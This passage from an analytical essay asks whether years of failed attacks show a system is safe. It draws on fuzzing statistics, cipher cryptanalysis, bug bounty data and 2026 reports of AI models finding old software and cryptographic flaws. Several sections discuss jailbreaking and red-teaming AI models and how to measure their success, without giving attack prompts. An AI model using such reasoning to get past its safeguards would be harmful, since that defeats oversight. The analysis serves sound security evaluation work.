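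Dependence between discoveries causes a different error. A single input can execute thousands of pieces of code, many of which can only be reached together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the 100th input enters a rarely visited part of a program, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. The paper proposes counting the inputs that reached something no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, with random fuzzing, the new estimator's typical error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

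The old estimator's errors usually overstated the risk, which wastes testing time but is otherwise safe. With adaptive fuzzing, the errors were much larger and occurred in both directions. One existing estimator underestimated the chance of a new discovery by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, and about 2,600 on average. Lee and Böhme's adaptive version overestimated it by a factor of about 33. An engineer's estimate could therefore differ by a factor of nearly 100,000 depending on which estimator they used.

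Some researchers have suggested waiting until adaptation no longer helps the fuzzer. They would judge that this point had been reached when the number of things seen once fell to the number seen twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test this, and warn that the bias may level off or even grow again during a run.

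Even in fuzzing, where the computer records every attempt and the code specifies how the search adapts, nobody has a dependable estimate for a search that learns. We are unlikely to do better with thousands of people attacking a chat model.

### From fuzzers to people

The same statistics apply to AI when a developer controls the sampling. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat kinds of failure as the species. Their method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen, and the developer can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that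 the chance of a new kind was below 10%, which is a defensible limit but far higher than one in a million.

Their method even lets testers concentrate on suspicious tasks, if they correct for it. If testers choose database tasks ten times as often as users do, a new failure on a database task counts as a tenth of a failure. To make this correction, testers must know the ratio of how often each task occurs in use to how often they choose it. The ratio must also have an upper limit, so testers can't ignore any task that users will bring.

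Public attacks meet neither condition. Nobody knows how likely a hobbyist is to try a given input, and there are many ordinary tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet, that someone looking for a jailbreak has no reason to try. Weighting the sample cannot correct for inputs that never appear in it.

Attackers also adapt. Li and colleagues' proof relies on a fixed source of inputs, for which the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testing goes on. They point out that if the chance could change arbitrarily between draws, "the problem would be hopeless", because past draws would carry no information about future ones. When people attack a model, the chance can jump after somebody publishes a new idea, as it did with the banks' security processors, so a month in which attackers find nothing doesn't limit what they might find in the next.

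Copying distorts the figures too. Suppose a forum has collected 1,000 successful attacks on a model, and ten of the techniques appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next success will use a new technique is 1%. If ten members then each repeat a different one of those ten techniques to check that it works, no technique appears only once and the estimate drops to zero, although nobody has learned anything about how many techniques remain undiscovered. Copying also inflates the number of attempts, just as repeated conversations inflate a record of ordinary use.

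### The missing count of failed attempts

The most basic difficulty is that the public record contains almost no failed attempts. People who find a jailbreak rarely post what they tried first, and people who give up usually post nothing. Five jailbreaks published in three months could have come from 50 attempts or 5 million, so the success rate per attempt could be one in ten or one in a million. If nobody has published a jailbreak, an assessor who doesn't know the number of attempts can't calculate even an upper limit on the success rate.

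A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the conversations and could try to count the attacks among them. But it would have to distinguish attackers from novelists writing violent plots and nurses asking about overdoses, and it would be most likely to miss the attacks that its safeguards also missed. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer doesn't have their conversations.

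The number of tries also changes what a reported success rate means. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that scored one answer per request for the first and 392 for the second. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries. The second method could therefore look far better even if it were no more effective on each try.

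### What attack data can support

One verified successful attack proves that a flaw exists, no matter who found it or how many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", but they object to inferring rates from such examples.

Researchers can also rank two systems fairly without knowing how people will use them. Suppose 200 searchers, working separately, attack both systems with the same goals and number of tries, and each tosses a coin to decide which system to attack first. Fifty of them break only system A, ten break only system B, and the rest break both or neither. If the systems were equally hard to break, a split at least this uneven among the 60 would occur less than once in a million such trials. System B is therefore almost certainly harder for these searchers to break when they pursue these goals. We couldn't infer from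 this result how often either system fails in use, and a different group of searchers might reverse the order.

To compare two systems fairly, whoever judges the attempts must also make the same kinds of mistake on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes on one system and successes counted as failures on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

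An organiser who records everyone who takes part, including those who fail, can get a rate by counting people instead of attempts. One person's attempts depend heavily on each other, but the results of two people who never communicate are much closer to independent. If 300 people drawn from the same pool each spend a day on a model and all fail, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the chance that the next person from that pool would succeed in a day. The organiser doesn't need to know how they chose their inputs, but it would help to use planted flaws to test whether they could have recognised a success.

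For a popular model, that is a weak assurance. If 10,000 similar people each spend a day on it, a 1% chance means about 100 of them will succeed, and if even one publishes the technique, others can use it. The limit also stops applying once searchers share what they learn, as they do in public.

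## Why are ciphers trusted after years of public attack, and how often has that trust failed?

Ciphers have no known failure rate either, and mathematicians have not proved that the ones in everyday use are secure. Banks trust a cipher such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, mainly because specialists have attacked it in public for more than 25 years and published how far they got.

### Public designs and safety margins

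A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie militaire* that an army's cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now take this to mean that only the key needs to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but not a whole system. Kerckhoffs's principle also makes public testing possible, because designers can publish a cipher for outsiders to study in full.

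The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose AES through a public competition. It invited proposals in 1997 and accepted 15 designs from around the world in 1998. Each team had good reason to look for flaws in its rivals' ciphers, and did so at open conferences. NIST named five finalists in 1999, and in October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

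Cryptographers consider a cipher broken, in the academic sense, if anyone finds a method that takes less work than trying every key, even if no computer could ever carry it out. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. By this strict standard, AES is already slightly broken. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) reduced the work to about 2¹²⁶, roughly a quarter of a full search. A computer that could test a billion billion keys a second would still need about 3 trillion years to complete the attack.

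Attacks on weakened versions of a cipher are more informative. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles the message in ten rounds. Analysts who can't break all ten can try five, then six, and publish the most they can break. When NIST chose Rijndael as the AES, the best attacks broke seven rounds, which left a margin of three.

AI models are now used to attack ciphers too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a reduced version of AES by Claude Mythos Preview, which also found the old flaw in FFmpeg. The reduced version had seven rounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the attack is 200 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier human attacks. That is a big gain, but the attack covers no more rounds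 than the ones from 2000.

When cryptographers publish an attack on seven rounds of a ten-round cipher, they are also reporting that they couldn't break all ten. Cryptography therefore has a public record of failed attempts by experts, which is mostly missing for AI jailbreaks.

### Why prize contests prove little

Companies have often offered a prize to anyone who can break their encryption, then advertised that nobody claimed it. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) that an unclaimed prize proves very little. Many of the contests were unfair because entrants got an encrypted message but not the cipher's design, which a real attacker could extract from the product. Nobody knew who had entered, how skilled they were or how long they had tried. The prizes were also too small to attract experts. Analysing a new cipher can take months,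 and an expert could earn more from consulting or win more respect by breaking a cipher that other people cared about.

The organiser of such a contest doesn't know two quantities from the earlier worked example: the number of attempts and the chance that everyone looked in the wrong place. The result is therefore clear only when someone wins the prize, which proves that the product is weak.

The AES competition dealt with each of Schneier's complaints about prize contests, although trust in AES arguably rests on the same kind of evidence, namely that nobody has broken it. The designs were public, the analysts were known experts who published under their own names, and a successful attack could establish an analyst's career. Schneier helped to design Twofish, one of the five finalists. He accepted public attack as a test, provided that capable people actually carried it out.

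I think the reply is right but incomplete. Long professional analysis is also limited, because analysts can use only the mathematics they know and they choose problems that look likely to yield a paper. The ciphers that failed after years of analysis show how much these limits matter.

### How trusted designs failed

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency. DES became a federal standard in 1977. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique in which the attacker encrypts pairs of similar messages and tracks how the differences between them spread through the cipher. It easily broke some other ciphers, including FEAL, a Japanese design from 1987, but was surprisingly ineffective against DES.

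Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, explained in 1994 that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, built the cipher to resist it, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. For about 16 years, outsiders could not tell from the absence of published differential attacks whether such attacks existed. The secrecy did not harm DES users, but the information could have helped the designers of FEAL.

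DES failed for a reason its critics had given at the start. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that its 56-bit key was too short because a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint. Software uses the fingerprint to check that a file is genuine. This check fails if someone can make two files with the same fingerprint, which is called a collision. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992, and researchers found a collision in a weakened setting within a year. Hans Dobbertin found a more worrying one in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the full function in 2004.

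SHA-1 came from the NSA in 1995 and lasted longer. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues showed how to find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. That was about 2,000 times less work, but still impractical. A team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first collision in 2017, so anyone who followed the literature had 12 years to replace SHA-1.

Even for MD5, the public record of attacks was incomplete. In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spyware that used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. Marc Stevens of CWI found that its makers had used a form of the attack that nobody had published.

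SIKE failed with much less warning. It was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break most public-key cryptography now in use. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying idea in 2011, and SIKE entered NIST's competition for post-quantum standards in 2017. In 2021 Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a deliberately small version. NIST moved SIKE into the competition's fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke Microsoft's small version in minutes and recovered a key for one of the proposed versions in about an hour on a single processor core.

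Earlier papers had found attacks on variants of the scheme, but not on the versions in the competition. The new attack relied on a theorem from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers had studied. Ernst Kani had published it in 1997, before SIKE was invented. Eleven years of attempts to break the scheme without that theorem made other kinds of flaw less likely, but they could hardly have revealed this one.

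| Design | Published | First public warning | First practical break in public | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1975 | 1977 | 1998 | 21 years |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | 2004 | 11 years |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years |
| SIKE | 2011 | 2022 | 2022 | Almost none |
| AES | 1998 | 2011, for all ten rounds | None | – |

These are famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often trust in a cipher fails. Daniel Bernstein's *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023) gives a better estimate for new designs. Researchers broke 48% of the 69 first-round submissions to NIST's post-quantum competition within about six years. They later broke 25% of those still unbroken when the first round ended, but the share was 36% among the submissions that NIST selected for the second round.

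The experts' favourites did worse than the designs that had merely survived so far, perhaps partly because analysts spent more time on the favourites. If so, some of the neglected designs look better only because fewer people tried to break them, and a design that survives a year or two of public attack still has a substantial chance of failing. Widely used standards have done much better and have usually failed slowly, although only designs that had already survived for some time became standards.

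### The findings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet services rely on. The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics from the start, so a software patch could not fix them. The companies say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

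The companies had told the US government first. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The milder *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued the same day, found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

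Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is outside the companies and the US government, confirmed the discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it concerns algorithms now in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is a second opinion, not an independent rediscovery.

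Anthropic and OpenAI say that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the research Anthropic published on November 30. That research concerned lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged Anthropic's attack impractical.

Nobody has officially named the algorithms or said how much work an attack would take, so "weaknesses" could mean anything from a modest speed-up to a practical break. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness, exactly when they found it, or how much of the work the models did. Whitehouse declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

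Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites and messaging apps rely on heavily to agree on keys and prove their identity, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", with the caution that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects both elliptic curves and RSA, an older public-key system. Tsai (2026) reproduces his post in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. These accounts don't fully agree, and none of them is official confirmation.

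We also don't know who else had found the weaknesses. As Soghoian points out, only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence that the NSA didn't know, but the history of DES is a reason for caution. The answer matters for past messages too, because the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later.

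### A new kind of searcher

Suppose Valsorda is right about elliptic curves. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed using them in 1985, so by 2025 they had survived 40 years of public analysis. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program that has run without failure gives them a 40/(40 + 10), or 80%, chance of surviving ten more. But the formula assumes that the next ten years will resemble the last forty. An AI model that can search the mathematics in ways people had not managed breaks that assumption, and the old record is little guide to what such a model will find.

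HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, had been under public review in a NIST process since 2023. In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, developed an attack that significantly weakened it. eSecurity Planet reported that the work took about 60 hours. No production system used HAWK, so the public process worked as intended.

The same reasoning affects how much to trust the replacements. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If only years of analysis mattered, moving away from elliptic curves would mean giving up a long record for a short one. Valsorda finds some reassurance in Anthropic's lattice research, since it suggests that the AI companies have been attacking the new standards too and have managed only a theoretical result. A few months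 of failed attacks by the attacker that broke the old system may be stronger evidence that the new one is secure than decades of failed attacks by people who couldn't break either.

That argument depends on how hard the companies tried and on whether they would tell us if they succeeded. They disclosed that the other weaknesses exist but are withholding the methods. But for some time before December 2, at least two companies knew of weaknesses that did not appear in the public record, so outsiders should not infer too much from a few months without disclosures.

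In July, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that there could be no better time for AI cryptanalysis to arrive, because the world is just now choosing its new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the best case, he said, we would gain real confidence in the mathematical problems behind them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI agree in principle, but they are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is a sensible precaution, but if it also keeps academics from using the best tools, a future lack of published attacks will be weaker evidence of security.

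### How AI models differ from ciphers

Several things that let ciphers earn trust through years of public attack are missing for AI models, whose developers might hope to earn trust in the same way.

Anyone can read the AES specification, and the cipher hasn't changed since it became a standard in 2001, so a paper about it from 2000 still describes what banks use today. Leading AI models are often replaced within months, and their developers keep the inner workings secret. People who search for attacks can use their skills on the next model, but their failed attacks on the old one are much weaker evidence that the new one is safe. A model that anyone can download is more like a cipher, since the downloaded copy never changes and outsiders can examine it in full. But most people use AI through a company's own service, where a secret safeguard classifier may be stopping many of the attacks.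 Keeping the classifier secret can be a reasonable defence, but some of the apparent security may disappear if the details leak, which is what Kerckhoffs wanted to avoid.

Cryptographers also agree on what a break is, and can usually check one. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up like the one on AES is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts may still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Even the most serious attacks on AI models can be hard to judge. If someone claims to have extracted usable instructions for a weapon, most people can't tell whether they would work, and nobody should try them to find out. Developers also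 rarely state how much effort their safeguards should withstand, whereas an attack on AES has to beat 2¹²⁸ steps.

Partial progress in attacking a model is difficult to measure. With a cipher, an attack on seven rounds out of ten gives a rough idea of the remaining margin. For the hash function SHA-1, a drop from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁹ in the steps needed to find a collision was a clear warning. A model has no rounds to remove, but developers could switch off one safeguard at a time, or record how many hours skilled searchers need to find a universal jailbreak and see whether the number falls. These figures would be useful but would depend on which searchers took part, and someone with a new idea might need only minutes. Cryptographers have this problem too, as the sudden break of SIKE showed.

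AI models have one advantage over ciphers, since anyone who can type can attack a chat model but few people have the training to attack a modern cipher. The attackers of chat models are therefore much more numerous and varied, so they should be less likely to all miss the same flaw, at least if it is one that people want to find.

But much of that crowd has little reason to keep trying after the easy ideas fail. Wang's attacks on hash functions made her famous, and cryptographers still cite them two decades later. A jailbreak may stop working within days of its publication, and the model it worked on may be retired within a year. Someone who works on AES for three months and only finds a new way to break seven rounds can still publish a respectable paper, but three months of failed jailbreaks usually leave nothing to publish. A developer that wants skilled outsiders to work that long will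 probably have to pay them.

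## How much do bug bounty programs find, and do the bugs run out?

Software companies have paid outsiders to report flaws since 1995, when the browser maker Netscape started the first bug bounty. Bounty programs keep dated records of who found what, so researchers can test whether flaws become scarce as people find and fix them. If so, it is a good sign when a program gets few new reports after years of many, but otherwise the decline may only show that people are looking for bugs elsewhere.

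### How fast the finds fall off

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, collected data on the rewards paid by 35 public bounty programs between late 2013 and early 2016. The programs were on HackerOne, a website that runs them for other organisations. On average, the number of rewarded bugs per week fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since the program opened. By this formula, the number in the tenth week is about 40% of the number in the first, and the number in the hundredth week is about 16%. If it fell as 1/*t*, as in the model Anderson used, the figures would be 10% and 1%.

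The decline is so slow that the total number of bugs found never levels off. On average, it grows by about half each time a bounty doubles in age. Some bounties didn't follow this pattern. Twitter's produced bugs at an almost constant rate, and discoveries in the bounty run by VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after it opened.

The total number of bugs found grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a bounty program with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each hunter found only a limited number of bugs in any one product. Maillart and colleagues took this as support for Brady and colleagues' theory that each tester exposes the software to a slightly different environment. A hunter finds the bugs that suit their skills and then few others, while a newcomer with different skills can still find more.

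That explanation is plausible, but the exponent is weak evidence for it. Large, popular products may both attract more hunters and contain more bugs. The data also cover only rewards, so they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

### Fewer bugs or fewer hunters?

Suppose a bounty program has 100 active hunters who send in 30 valid reports a month, and a year later it receives only 12 a month. All 100 hunters may still be searching but finding 60% fewer bugs each because the easy ones have gone, or 60 hunters may have left while the remaining 40 find as many as before. The company sees the same fall in both cases, but its product has become harder to attack only in the first.

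Hunters have good financial reasons to leave a bounty for new ones. Maillart and colleagues estimated the expected payoff from a hunter's *k*-th bug by multiplying the chance of finding that many by the total reward for doing so. Within a single bounty, the chance fell as 1/*k*^1.85 while the reward grew as *k*^1.40, so the payoff at the tenth bug was only about a third of the payoff at the first. For hunters who spread their work over many bounties, the payoff was about one and a half times as high at the tenth bug as at the first. New bounties drew reports away from existing ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional launch in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing bounty.

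Hunters give similar reasons. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 56 hunters what influenced them, had 159 rate the resulting list of 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. When hunters chose between bounties, scope mattered most, meaning the systems and flaws the company would pay for. A wide scope gives them a better chance of finding something.

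Reputation ranked near the bottom, which is surprising because people often describe hackers as glory-seekers. But most people who rated the factors were probably hunters the researchers contacted because they had a recent public report, so the survey provides little evidence about people who tried and gave up.

The hunters' worst problems were companies that didn't reply and disputes over how serious a bug was. A company could therefore receive fewer reports just by answering them slowly, which would make its product look safer.

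Reports of jailbreaks in an AI model may likewise become rare either because its developer has fixed the weaknesses or because attackers have moved on to a newer model. To tell which, an assessor would need to know how long people kept trying, and even Maillart and colleagues had no data on how much time bug hunters spent searching.

### Chromium and Firefox

Web browsers provide a longer record. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 from 2012 to 2022 about Firefox. They looked at how often a second person independently reported a flaw that somebody had already reported. Developers try out changes in development versions before releasing them to ordinary users, and the researchers compared the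 two:

| | Chromium, released | Chromium, development | Firefox, released | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days from report to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |
| Flaws that someone rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |

In Chromium, released versions had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters as pre-release versions, and each flaw stayed open about 6.5 times as long. A second person therefore had roughly 43 times as much opportunity to find a flaw, but rediscovery was only twice as common. Flaws in released versions therefore seem to be much harder to find, presumably because testers have already removed the easy ones. The Firefox figures support this less strongly, since opportunity was about equal and the rediscovery rate was a quarter lower in released versions. The number of reporters is only a rough measure of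 effort, because some people report one flaw and others report hundreds.

Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the first report of a flaw. The chance of rediscovery then dropped quickly and levelled off, with occasional rediscoveries long afterwards. Atefi and colleagues concluded that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, and that the others may remain hidden for a long time. A fall in reports soon after launch may therefore mean only that people have already found the easy flaws.

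Company staff and outsiders also reported different kinds of flaws, which is a good reason to have both. It is less clear that either group looks where attackers do. The researchers could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, relatively few of the outsiders' reports concerned the part of the browser that these exploited flaws affected most often. With 18 cases this could easily be chance, but a bounty program can receive thousands of reports and still miss the flaws that attackers exploit.

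### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, and the security analyst Dan Geer addressed the question in a speech that year. Geer said that removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a product has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand.

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, argued in 2004 that finding vulnerabilities might not be worth the effort. Publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw, and they can use it against everyone who hasn't updated. The fix prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw, which is unlikely if there are very many flaws. Rescorla examined the vulnerability records of several operating systems and found no clear evidence that the number left to find was falling.

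In such records, new flaws can hide a decline in old ones because programmers keep adding code. To separate the two, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's 2006 study of OpenBSD traced each vulnerability reported over seven and a half years to the version in which it first appeared. About 62% had been there since before the first version they studied, from 1998. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent, which is the best early evidence that flaws can run out. The decline was slow, and half of the old vulnerabilities that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years.

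Ozment and Schechter's study could count only the flaws people had found. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in a feature added in 1998, so it was there for most or all of the period in which they measured an improvement, and nobody reported it for another two decades. The improvement was probably real, but it concerned the kinds of flaws that people at the time knew how to find.

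Rediscovery rates are also evidence of whether bugs run out, because two people searching the same product should often find the same flaw if flaws are sparse, and rarely if they are dense. Schneier conjectured that when one person finds a vulnerability, another probably has just found it or soon will. Most of the estimates that Atefi and colleagues review are lower than that would imply. Ozment found 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.7% of the total. Matthew Finifter and colleagues put the average rediscovery rate for Chromium at 4.6%. Trey Herr and colleagues argued that the true rate was higher than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work.

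These percentages depend on how long a flaw stays open. In released versions of Chromium, where fixes took 81 days on average, 8.6% of flaws had a second finder. At a constant rate of rediscovery, about a third of flaws left open for a year would have a second finder. The actual share would be lower because most rediscoveries happen early.

Public reports also miss some rediscoveries. Bounties typically don't pay for duplicates, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw has little reason to report it, and a criminal has none. A low rediscovery rate doesn't prove that flaws are dense, either. Two specialists may look in different places and so rarely find the same flaw.

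Easy flaws seem to be sparse enough to run out, while harder ones are numerous enough that ten years of bounties can leave many undiscovered. This undermines Rescorla's argument as applied to easy flaws, because attackers would soon have found them anyway. For harder flaws, his argument depends on attackers being no better at searching than they were in 2004.

### What AI searchers found in 2026

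Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in Firefox in 2025, between 17 and 31 each month, according to figures reproduced by Willison. An observer could reasonably have thought that bug hunters and staff were finding a few subtle bugs about as fast as programmers introduced them.

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 more fixes in a single release. Mozilla made 423 fixes in April, according to Willison's figures, which would have taken about 20 months at the average pace of 2025.

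The number of outside reports rose too. HEAL Security gives 41 for April, more than the total from all sources in any month of 2025.

Most of these bugs, on their own, would not have let an attacker take over a computer. Firefox has several layers of protection, which Willison notes blocked many of the AI's attempts. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found into working attacks only twice in several hundred tries, in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview and got 181 working attacks, as reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

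Microsoft had a similar experience with SharePoint, which companies and governments use to store and share documents. An internal presentation obtained by ProPublica showed that Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April alone. The engineers planned to deal with those first, then start on about 300 moderate ones. Across all its products, Microsoft released more than 200 patches in June, which industry experts called a record, and more than 600 in July.

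An engineering manager told colleagues that the bugs were "not profound and exotic, but they're real", and that many were exploitable. Outside hunters had probably missed so many ordinary bugs in such a popular product partly because most of them don't have the source code, which Microsoft's engineers could give the model.

That explanation doesn't work for open-source software, where AI searchers found flaws that had been in public view for decades:

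| Software | What it does | Age of oldest reported flaw | AI searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPICS | Controls physics experiments | 31.5 years | Cipher, from Causal Security |
| OpenBSD | Operating system | 27 years | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Linux | Operating system | 23 years | Claude Code |
| Firefox | Web browser | 20 years | Mythos Preview and other models |
| EDK II | Starts up servers and PCs | 18 years | Google's and Anthropic's models, separately |
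| FFmpeg | Processes video | 16 years | Claude Mythos Preview |

The searches were often quick and cheap. A security consultant quoted in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026) said that Cipher found four flaws in EPICS in three hours and 49 minutes. He attributed the flaws' long survival to the culture of laboratories, which value uninterrupted operation and may leave a system unchanged for years. For OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen others findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

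How they organised the search may have mattered as much as the model's skill. They had the model rank a project's files by how likely each was to contain a bug, then told each copy to focus on a different file, starting with the most likely. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a simpler version, a script that went through every source file in the Linux kernel. Bounty hunters choose where to look and tend to go where they expect a reward, whereas an AI searcher will also examine dull files that no human would pick.

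People missed the flaw in EDK II, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, despite checking the code repeatedly. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, programmers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and others had fuzzed it. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that researchers had published nine other flaws in the same networking package in January 2024 without finding this one.

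### Several AI searchers, one flaw

The EDK II flaw went 18 years without a public report. Google's firmware team then found it in May, and Anthropic's model found it independently in early September.

Something similar happened with the decades-old flaws in PHP. According to Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, the security firm Calif reported the first flaw on August 11 while working under an OpenAI program, and another firm, Wiz, followed on August 24. On September 18, OpenAI independently reported the same root cause, along with further ways to exploit it. Eadicicco (2026), in *AI helped find a critical security flaw affecting 70% of the internet*, reports that all three had used AI.

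After one of the researchers mentioned only that a PHP bug was coming, a team at a fourth company, the software security firm Chainguard, found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris, who has organised joint disclosures since 2008, expects many more cases in which several AI-assisted finders report flaws in the same widely used code.

These cases suggest that rediscovery is becoming much more common than the 5% to 9% seen when humans found the bugs, but they aren't enough to estimate a new rate. Journalists covered the PHP flaw partly because several companies found it, and nobody has published how many of the thousands of other bugs found by AI were found more than once. The finders also weren't fully independent, since Calif and OpenAI were working together and Chainguard's team knew there was something to find.

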